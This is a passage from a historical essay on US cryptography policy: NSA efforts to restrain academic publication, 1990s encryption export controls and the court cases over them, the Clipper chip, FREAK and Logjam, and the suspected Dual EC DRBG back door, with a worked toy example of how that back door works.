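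The NSA started its own programme of unclassified grants and made its first award in the 1982 budget year. Inman also got the Office of Naval Research, a large military funder of university science, to agree to coordinate its grants with the agency. Military funders rarely have to explain why they reject a proposal, so nobody outside the agencies can tell how much cryptography research this coordination prevented.

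### The voluntary review

The NSA sometimes had more success by asking researchers not to publish. Cipher Deavours, an editor of Cryptologia, told the House subcommittee in 1980 that the agency had kept three articles out of the journal in three years. Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories withdrew a paper on breaking an obsolete cipher machine after NSA staff apparently visited him. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, withdrew an article on prime numbers that they had offered after someone put pressure on their superiors. The third article was Deavours's own, a hundred pages on how the Poles had solved the German Enigma machine before the war. He had sent it to the agency as a courtesy, and about three months later someone called to ask him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". He was willing to comply but wanted a decent reason.

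Inman had meanwhile asked an internal panel what to do about academic cryptography. It gave him the options of doing nothing, seeking a new law, or persuading researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law with powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was protective of academic freedom. Hellman, who had begun talking with Inman, told him that a law would not help, because resentful academics would give a hundred talks about a result before submitting it to a journal.

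The NSA's remaining option was persuasion. In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and called for a dialogue with academics. In response the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. The NSF funded the group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included the NSA's chief lawyer, a representative of the AMS, and Davida.

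The members had no security clearances and did not ask for them, so they could not examine the evidence that publication did harm. The NSA's lawyer asked them to accept on faith that it did. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, while reserving judgement on whether it was desirable. The House committee complained that they had accepted claims of threats that nobody would specify, and that by mid-September they still had not received the Justice Department's opinion that the export rules were unconstitutional. Deavours, who sat in on a meeting, thought that few of the members knew any cryptology and that those who had consulted for the NSA were hardly impartial.

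The NSA wanted a law that would either require review before publication or punish authors afterwards. The group rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed and partly because it thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. In 1981 it proposed a trial on these terms:

- The NSA, after consulting the scientific societies, would define the subjects it cared about and invite authors to send it manuscripts on them when they submitted them to a journal.
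- It would return each paper promptly and might ask the author to change or delete passages or to delay publication, explaining why "to the extent feasible".
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could decline to take part, and could ignore anything the NSA asked for.

Davida alone dissented. He argued that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from its applications because, as he had already told Congress, cheap microprocessors let a competent person turn a published procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the country needed controls.

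By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought that two of them affected national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors that satisfied everyone. The NSA was still unhappy, mainly because journals received manuscripts at the same time it did, so a "blockbuster" paper might be published before the agency's reviewers had finished reading it.

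Two years later Pierce judged that the scheme had failed. He cited the journalist James Bamford, who wrote that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. He also pointed out that the NSA was not bound by the group's proposal and had threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers stayed away, which undermined the claim that the scheme was voluntary. He thought earlier voluntary schemes in the United States had a mixed record. Press censorship largely failed in the First World War because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War with a narrow code that named specific military information, but a voluntary scheme for businesses in the 1950s was unpopular and mostly ineffective. Pierce wanted Congress to replace the export rules with a limited system of compulsory review that would satisfy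 the First Amendment.

Judging by Wallerstein's figures, "all but ignored" seems too strong. He estimated that the whole field produced fewer than a hundred papers a year, so the 46 sent to the NSA were a considerable share, though some may have come from MIT, which routinely sent the agency its papers. The scheme did fail by the NSA's own standard, that it should see every sensitive paper before publication, because an author with a major result could simply not send it. Yet it lasted about ten years, according to Stanford Magazine, until commercial uses of cryptography multiplied and it fell apart. The scheme served researchers well, because the NSA had a chance to object but they kept the final decision.

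### What publication changed

In December 1997 GCHQ disclosed that its staff had discovered public-key cryptography first. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there on communications security, had shown that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, though he could not find a practical method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had just joined, found one that was essentially RSA. The following year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ did not use any of this work at the time and kept it secret until a few weeks after Ellis died.

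In 1980, Inman testified that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea that outside cryptographers had published. The House committee replied, fairly, that nobody could check this. GCHQ's papers support his claim about public-key cryptography, at least if he was counting the British among the collaborators.

The British discovery weakens the case that Hellman's refusal to keep quiet was decisive. Merkle also had the central idea independently, as a student at Berkeley. His professor did not see the point of it, and a journal editor later told him that it was outside the mainstream of cryptographic research. At least three groups had the idea within about six years. If Hellman had withheld his paper, as the NSA would have liked, somebody else would probably have published something similar before long.

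Cocks's method stayed secret for 24 years because everyone who knew of it worked for an agency that could order them to keep quiet. Meanwhile, the published version, RSA, spread. After Scientific American described it in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Anyone could now use and test the new ciphers, and in 1982 Rivest's collaborator Adi Shamir broke a scheme that Merkle and Hellman had published four years earlier. By the mid-1990s RSA was protecting purchases made through web browsers. The world would probably have got public-key cryptography without publication, but publication made it available sooner and let people outside government find flaws in the ciphers.

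The damage to the NSA seems to have been smaller than Inman feared. He told Stanford Magazine that the agency lost less than it had projected because foreign governments were slower to adopt the new ciphers than he had expected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman said that people inside the NSA told him much the same in the 1980s. The agency's records on this remain secret, but Inman had no motive to play down a harm he had spent years warning about.

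### How Hellman and Inman judged themselves

Hellman came to think he had done the right thing for bad reasons. When he was deciding in 1976 whether to go public about the short key, it occurred to him to "forget about what's right" because he would never have a greater effect on society. At the time he believed he had put the thought aside and decided on the merits, since the United States was the most computerised country and had the most to lose from weak ciphers. Five years later he watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which scientists who had built the atomic bomb tried to explain why they had carried on after Germany's defeat. He concluded that they had first decided what they wanted to do and then found a justification, and that he had done the same.

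In hindsight, Hellman would still have published. But he told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had magnified every argument on his side and tried to discredit the NSA's arguments even when they were valid, and that he should not have cast the agency as Darth Vader and himself as Luke Skywalker. He also said that nothing the agency could have told him in the 1970s would have stopped him, because his ego was too involved. His account weakens the case for relying on a researcher's conscience to decide what is safe to publish.

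He also did not think that scientists should publish everything. He said that if he discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, it would be unethical to publish it without warning, because that would expose everyone who relied on RSA. He would want to give users time to change their systems first, but he admitted that he had no good answer for how to warn so many people.

Inman's views changed more. He and Hellman became friends, and by 2014 he was as worried about weak protection for private computer systems as Hellman had been in the 1970s, citing the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have worried less about damage to the NSA's eavesdropping and would have asked how quickly the academics could get their ciphers into use.

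## Export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

The arms export rules that J. A. Meyer cited against the Cornell speakers in 1977 mattered little to business at the time. American companies exported only $1.8 million worth of cryptographic devices in 1979, according to Pierce. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to put encryption into programs for millions of customers, and anyone with a modem could send a program abroad in minutes. Programmers, cryptographers and companies fought the rules for most of the decade, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of them.

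### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

The United States put cipher equipment on its Munitions List because armies and diplomats had long been the main users of ciphers. The State Department licensed exports of items on the list with advice from the NSA. The list covered whatever was "inherently military in character", regardless of who would use it, so a program for protecting a company's payroll fell under the same rules as an army's cipher machine.

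At Congress's request, a committee of scientists, lawyers and former officials reviewed the policy in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Officials told the committee that they wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong ciphers, although they knew they could not prevent it for ever. They said they also wanted to see what companies were building, which exporters had to reveal to get a licence.

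Companies preferred the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, to which the government has more recently added advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, could refuse a licence only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse for general reasons, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

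In 1992 the Software Publishers Association and the government agreed on a way to move mass-market software to the Commerce list. The software had to use one of two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. If it used the RSA algorithm to deliver that key, the number an attacker had to factor could be at most 512 bits long. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without inviting public comment. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

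A computer that tries a billion keys a second gets through all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. Each added bit doubles the work, so the same computer needs about 2.3 years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). A 128-bit key would take it about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. On average an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which halves each figure.

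A 40-bit key therefore gave almost no protection to someone the NSA had singled out. It could still hamper the agency's bulk surveillance, because at 18 minutes a message, one such computer could break only about 80 messages a day. The NSA found much of its intelligence by scanning large volumes of unencrypted traffic. The National Research Council committee thought this would become "vastly more difficult" if most people encrypted their messages, even with exportable ciphers. This gave officials a reason to worry more about encryption built into ordinary software than about specialist products. Major powers already had their own ciphers that nobody could break in practice, and American export rules could not affect those.

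The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser that could use 128-bit keys, but far more Americans used the free download, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which users could replace with a stronger one themselves.

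### Breaking keys in public

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to read an order sent to Netscape's online shop and encrypted with a 40-bit key. He used idle computers at three French institutions and found the key in eight days. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted looser export rules, began offering prizes for breaking messages encrypted with longer keys.

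| Date | Key | Who broke it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | An MIT undergraduate | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Rocke Verser and volunteers | Thousands of ordinary computers | 96 days |
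| February 1998 | 56 bits | The volunteer network distributed.net | Tens of thousands of ordinary computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation | One machine, built for under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The foundation and distributed.net together | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

The MIT student's computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, less than a thousandth of the rate in the calculation above, but it could still have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group for internet users, built its machine because officials had been telling Congress that 56-bit keys were very hard to break. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second, enough to test every 56-bit key in nine days. Hellman and Diffie had warned in the 1970s that somebody with enough money could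 build such a machine, and twenty years later a small charity could afford one.

### Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Phil Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, was writing a program to encrypt ordinary people's e-mail and hurried to release it before any such law could pass. He gave away the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in June 1991. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. The first version used a cipher of Zimmermann's own that turned out to be weak, and in 1992 he replaced it with a 128-bit cipher from Switzerland.

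Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in early 1993, and a federal prosecutor in California spent almost three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million. He had not sent the program abroad himself, and the rules were unclear on whether posting a file in the United States counted as exporting it. In 1994 the State Department told one law firm that a client could post such software if the name of the directory holding it changed every few minutes and a notice limited it to Americans and Canadians. The advice was not binding on the department, even in that client's case.

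In 1995 MIT Press printed the whole PGP program as a book, which anyone could buy abroad and scan into a computer. The prosecutor closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. Zimmermann's defiance had brought him three years of legal trouble, but PGP stayed in circulation, and the case had shown that the government could not get such a program back.

PGP had less effect on the NSA's daily work. The committee pointed out that separate security programs were less convenient than encryption built into a word processor or browser, so fewer people used them and they threatened intelligence gathering less. After 1991, anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it, but most people's e-mail remained readable.

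### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The government feared a mass market for phones that the police could not tap. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack with 80-bit keys. Each chip had its own permanent key, and a copy would be split between two government agencies. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves and listen. The scheme was voluntary, but the government would buy Clipper phones and allow companies to export them.

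More than three dozen cryptographers and privacy experts asked President Clinton to drop the plan, and over 40,000 people signed an electronic petition against it. Critics distrusted a cipher they could not inspect and doubted that foreigners would buy phones the American government could tap. Nearly all the written comments the government's standards agency received opposed the chip, according to the National Research Council committee. The agency adopted it anyway in February 1994.

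Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, then tested a prototype computer card that used the same system. To let the police listen, the sending chip attached a 128-bit block to each conversation. The block held the conversation's temporary key, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. It also held the chip's identity number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number the chip calculated from the rest. The receiving chip decrypted a conversation only if the checksum was right.

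A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes on his card. The user could then send that block instead of the real one. The other person's chip would decrypt the conversation normally, while the police would recover a useless key. Blaze made his result public in June 1994. The NSA did not dispute it, but thought that few people would go to so much trouble over a phone call.

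The NSA was probably right about that, since anyone who wanted to escape Clipper could use something else, and the flaw alone would not have doomed the chip. But the flaw supported critics' complaint about secret designs, because within months an outsider had found a mistake that the agency's designers had missed or accepted. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks. Hardly anyone except the government bought Clipper phones. The campaigners only had to persuade people not to buy them, which is much easier than persuading a government to repeal a rule.

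### Three lawsuits over source code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string from which nobody can recover the message. He thought this distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle, a method of turning such a function into a cipher, to show why. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that his academic paper, his program and his written instructions were all munitions. The program filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

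Bernstein sued in February 1995, and that June the State Department conceded that it did not restrict the paper. On 15 April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case. According to the Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she was the first judge to rule that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment.

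On 9 December 1996, Judge Patel of the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had just moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint. The Commerce Department's new rules let people export a printed program but still required a licence to export the same program on a disk or over the internet. On 25 August 1997 Patel struck those rules down too, but she suspended her order while the government appealed.

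On 6 May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Patel's decision by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority objected to the rules on three grounds. The rules required a licence before publication, let officials refuse a licence for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and lacked safeguards. The 90-day deadline for a decision did not apply if officials referred the case to the president, and an applicant could not go to court.

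The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it, and that cryptographers write it to explain ideas to one another. The majority compared source code to equations, and had "no doubt" that courts would examine a rule requiring mathematicians to obtain a licence before publishing equations as a prior restraint. The dissenting judge accepted that source code could express ideas but thought it did so too rarely to justify striking down the whole scheme.

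That month, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called the ruling's survival a "huge" if. On 30 September the full court voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules again before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to Patel. Bernstein complained that the new rules still burdened him. In July 2003 Patel dismissed the case because Bernstein no longer faced a real threat. OODA Loop's *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* reported that the government had by then given assurances that it would not enforce parts of the rules.

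In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer at the telecommunications company Qualcomm, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs but needed a licence to export a disk with the same programs on it. He sued, and on 22 March 1996 a judge in Washington ruled against him, holding that the courts could not review what the department put on its list of controlled items and that the rule regulated what the disk could do rather than any idea. In January 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, and Karn never won a ruling.

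Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who taught a course on computing and the law, had withheld his own material for fear of breaking the export rules. He sued in 1996 and lost on 2 July 1998, when a judge held that encryption source code was mainly functional. On 4 April 2000 an appeals court reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. Among the three cases, this is the only appeals ruling on the question that still stands. The ruling came almost three months after the government relaxed the rules.

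### The 1996 report and the government's retreat

Thirteen of the sixteen members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances. After seeing the secret evidence, they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without it. In 1980, by contrast, the NSA's lawyer had asked the Public Cryptography Study Group to take the harm from publication on faith.

The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them. Companies should be able to easily export products with 56-bit DES if they gave the government the technical details in confidence. Stronger products should go quickly to approved companies that agreed to hand over decrypted information when the law required it. Officials should grant licences unless they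 had a good reason to refuse.

The committee expected 56 bits to be good enough for most purposes for about ten years, because only very well-funded organisations could search so many keys. But American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported that many cryptographers already thought it was only a matter of time before hackers caught up, and that the NSA had rebuffed banks that wanted to use a stronger form of DES. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine proved the cryptographers right.

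In late 1996, the government transferred control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department and eased exports of products with "key recovery", a version of the Clipper idea in which someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it retreated from that requirement in 1998, when it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally and on stronger ones for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

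The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, also let people post publicly available source code on the internet without a licence if they notified the government. Bernstein's lawyers objected that someone who printed the same code on paper did not have to notify anyone.

### Why the government gave way

The court rulings best explain the exemption for published source code. The government lost to Bernstein in May 1999, and that ruling still stood in September, when the government announced that it would relax the controls. But the rulings do not explain why companies could now export strong encryption products. Microsoft and Netscape sold object code, the translated form that computers run. The appeals judges expressly gave no opinion on object code, and no court ever ordered the government to let the companies export it.

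Industry pressed hardest on lost sales, though its figures were poor. Estimates ranged from $160 million in known losses for 1993 to as much as $60 billion a year in computer sales at risk by 2000. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of a hundred. The harm was hard to measure because foreign customers rarely explain why they reject an American product, and people who buy a spreadsheet with weak encryption mainly want the spreadsheet. The argument still persuaded many in Congress. By 1999, more than 250 of the 435 House members had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

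Foreign competition was feared in 1996 but still limited. An American security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but the government found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The committee briefly examined foreign security products and found a British one that accepted single-character keys and an Israeli one with a master password supplied by the vendor. The fear was better founded by 1999, when France abandoned much of its strict control of encryption and Germany came out in favour of strong products.

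American officials had tried to hold other governments to common limits. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on 56-bit encryption and restrict stronger products. But each government still had to write the changes into its own law, as Koops noted in *Crypto Law Survey*.

The companies would probably have won looser rules without Zimmermann, Blaze or Bernstein, because online trade was growing and needed encryption. But they might have settled for less. The industry had accepted 40-bit keys in 1992, and in 1996 IBM and ten other companies formed an alliance to develop key recovery. People who publicly broke 40-bit and then 56-bit keys made those lengths hard to defend. In 1997 Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and eight others published a report arguing that stores of spare keys would be expensive and attract thieves.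 The researchers mainly made it harder for the government and industry to agree on weak encryption or on spare keys for the police.

### FREAK and Logjam

Web servers kept supporting the weak "export" ciphers after 2000 so that old browsers could still connect, and most operators never switched them off. In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser contacts a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, could change the browser's request to one for export encryption. The server would then reply with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, Apple's Safari and several other browsers accepted this key, which they had not requested.

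The attacker could then factor the 512-bit number, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic between browser and server. Many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could reuse one factorization in many attacks. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable to FREAK, including the NSA's public site.

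Two months later another group of researchers announced Logjam, which used the same trick on the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. The flaw was in the rules for secure connections rather than in particular browsers, so all the major browsers were vulnerable. The method depends on a large prime number, which many servers can safely share if it is long enough. The export rules had limited it to 512 bits, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute. Among the million most popular websites, about eight per cent of those that offered secure connections were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by refusing such short primes. The government had dropped the export rules fifteen years earlier.

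## The random number generator with a suspected back door, 2004 to 2015

The 40-bit limit was public in the export rules, but in September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had also weakened encryption in secret, through a published standard for generating random numbers. The method it supplied seemed to contain a back door, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows a secret defeat a security system. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, commented under the blog post *Severing Ties with the NSA* (2013) that this was the closest mathematicians had come to mass surveillance, most of which seemed to rely on engineering and computing.

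### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers generate new secret numbers and use them to agree on a key. If an attacker can predict those numbers, they can work out the key without searching for it, so a 128-bit key is no safer than a 40-bit one.

Computers are bad at producing random numbers, so they collect a little physical randomness, and a program called a pseudorandom generator expands it into as many numbers as they need. The generator keeps an internal number called its state. For each random number, it computes a new state from the old one, then computes an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, so nobody should be able to work backwards from an output to the state.

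Attackers can see some of the generator's outputs because a server sends one random number unencrypted at the start of a secure web connection. The server usually takes its secret number from the same generator moments later.

### How the back door works

The generator was Dual EC DRBG, short for "dual elliptic curve deterministic random bit generator". In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2 when one keeps only the remainders after dividing by a fixed prime. To add two points on the curve, one draws the line through them, finds where it meets the curve again, and reverses the sign of y. To add a point to itself, one uses the tangent at that point. The point nQ is Q added to itself n times. Computing nQ from n is fast, but on a large curve no publicly known method could recover n from Q and nQ.

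The standard fixed two public points, P and Q. To produce a number, the generator replaced its state s with the x-coordinate of sP, then multiplied Q by the new state and output the x-coordinate of the result.

With the prime 17 and Q = (5, 1), the arithmetic is small enough to do by hand. The line through Q and 2Q = (6, 3) has slope 2, and the rule gives 3Q = (10, 6). The first nine multiples of Q are:

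| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nQ | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The multiples of Q repeat after 19 additions. The points 10Q to 18Q are mirror images of the points in the table, so 16Q has the same x-coordinate as 3Q. Suppose the designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6). The generator starts in state 2.

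1. It computes 2P, which is 6Q = (16, 13), so its new state is 16.
2. It computes 16Q = (10, 11) and gives out 10.
3. For the next number it computes 16P, which is 48Q. Taking away two rounds of 19 leaves 10Q = (7, 11), so the next state is 7.

The designer sees only the output, 10. Two points on the curve have that x-coordinate, (10, 6) and (10, 11), and the designer can use either. Multiplying (10, 6) by 3 gives 9Q = (7, 6). Its x-coordinate, 7, is the generator's next state, from which the designer can compute that the next two outputs will be 0 and 16. This works because the output came from 16Q, and 3 times 16Q is the same as 16 times 3Q, which is 16P.

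Anyone can find d on this curve by trying 18 numbers, but the main curve in the standard had about 2^256 points. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, that a secret number d linking P and Q must exist on such a curve, whoever chose the points. Someone who chose both points at random would not know d, but someone who started from d and computed P would. Mathematicians could therefore prove that d existed, but no calculation could show them whether anybody knew it.

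The real standard dropped the top 16 of the x-coordinate's 256 bits and released the other 240. This hardly hinders an attacker, who can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, discard those that do not match a point on the curve, multiply the remaining points by d and check which one predicts the next output. If the standard had dropped half the bits, the attacker would have had 2^128 possibilities, too many to try.

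Dropping so few bits also made the outputs slightly less than random. Only about half of all 256-bit numbers are x-coordinates of points on the curve. Each 240-bit output can come from 65,536 different 256-bit numbers. Usually about 32,768 of those are valid x-coordinates, but the count varies slightly between outputs, and outputs with higher counts come up slightly more often.

### What the drafters knew

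The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that had adopted the Clipper chip, published the standard in June 2006. NIST had worked on it with the NSA in X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. Anyone could buy X9's standards, but having to pay kept most academics away. The draft contained four generators, and the NSA had supplied two of them, including Dual EC.

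*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) is a reconstruction of much of what happened, based on e-mails and drafts that journalists and campaigners had obtained from NIST. (Daniel Bernstein is the mathematician who sued over the export rules.) John Kelsey, one of NIST's two authors, lacked expertise in elliptic curves. In a note in one draft he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked "the NSA guys" to check the passage. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could have been generated by a method that left no such key, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

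That private key was the secret an eavesdropper would need. Kelsey said ten years later that he had not seen why the answer mattered. But Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, did see the danger, and by January 2005 they had applied for a patent that covered both using the back door and avoiding it. The patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, under the secrecy law that had been used against George Davida in 1978. Nobody imposed a secrecy order, and the application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard. Brown said later that he had tried to make the danger known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He said he had expected the later publicity to get the default points removed from the standard.

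Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the same problem to the drafting group in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to qualify for certification, but that others could reasonably choose their own. NIST added a method for choosing other points, but advised against using it and would certify only implementations that used the NSA's points.

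In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's outputs were biased. Two cryptographers in Eindhoven, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, improved his attack in May. Gjøsteen granted that the practical effect was modest. But Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its rivals, and its supporters justified this by saying that its security rested on a hard mathematical problem. A demonstrable flaw in its mathematics undermined that justification. NIST kept the generator unchanged at the NSA's urging. Dropping many more bits from each output would have removed the bias and also closed the back door.

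### The warning and its limits

In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the attack in a short talk at Crypto, the main annual conference of cryptographers. That November the security expert Bruce Schneier argued, in Wired's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007), that the generator made no engineering sense. He said it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly, and that compatibility with older products didn't justify it because generators are easy to swap. He advised readers not to use it under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm.

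Most academic cryptographers thought the matter was closed because they assumed nobody sensible would use Dual EC. But dozens of certified products on NIST's own public list included it. RSA Security, which had offered prizes in the 1990s for breaking weak keys, had made it the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to build their products. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default.

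The critics also missed a change to the standard. In the 2006 version, a program could mix fresh input, such as the time, into the state before each request. This spoiled the attack in many cases, because someone who had seen a single output would compute a state that the generator never used. In March 2007 NIST added one more multiplication by P at the end of each request, before any fresh input went in. An attacker could now recover a state the generator had used, and then had only to guess the input. The official purpose was to protect a number already generated if someone later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler design would have done that better without helping an attacker. The mathematician Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014, according to *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*.

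To measure how much damage the back door could do, Bernstein, Lange and eight others replaced P and Q in several widely used security libraries with points whose d they knew, and attacked secure web connections. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took at most about two seconds against one version of BSAFE and 64 minutes against another. The second attack took longer because that version revealed only 28 bytes in a row, which left 32 bits to guess. The attack on Microsoft's library took between one and three hours. OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web relied on, had a bug that made Dual EC fail its own start-up test, so probably nobody had used it there.

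Whoever recovered a server's state could also read its later connections and attack old recorded traffic. The NSA would not necessarily have been the only party able to do this, since anyone who stole d, or an intruder who replaced the points, could have done it too. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and cryptographers worked out that someone had swapped the Q in its copy of Dual EC.

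### The Snowden documents and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had copied. The documents described a "SIGINT Enabling" project whose aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, and that the agency had privately called its effort to get the method through the international standards body "a challenge in finesse".

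Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the NSA was rather blunt in its effort to get Dual EC into an international standard. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had nearly finished its own draft on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005.

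Within days of the press reports, NIST told everyone to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment (NIST, 2013). It removed Dual EC from the draft in April 2014 and issued the final revision in June 2015. Published mathematics had shown for six years that a back door was possible, but NIST acted only after a few sentences from secret memos leaked. It wanted evidence that someone had made a back door, and only a leak could supply that.

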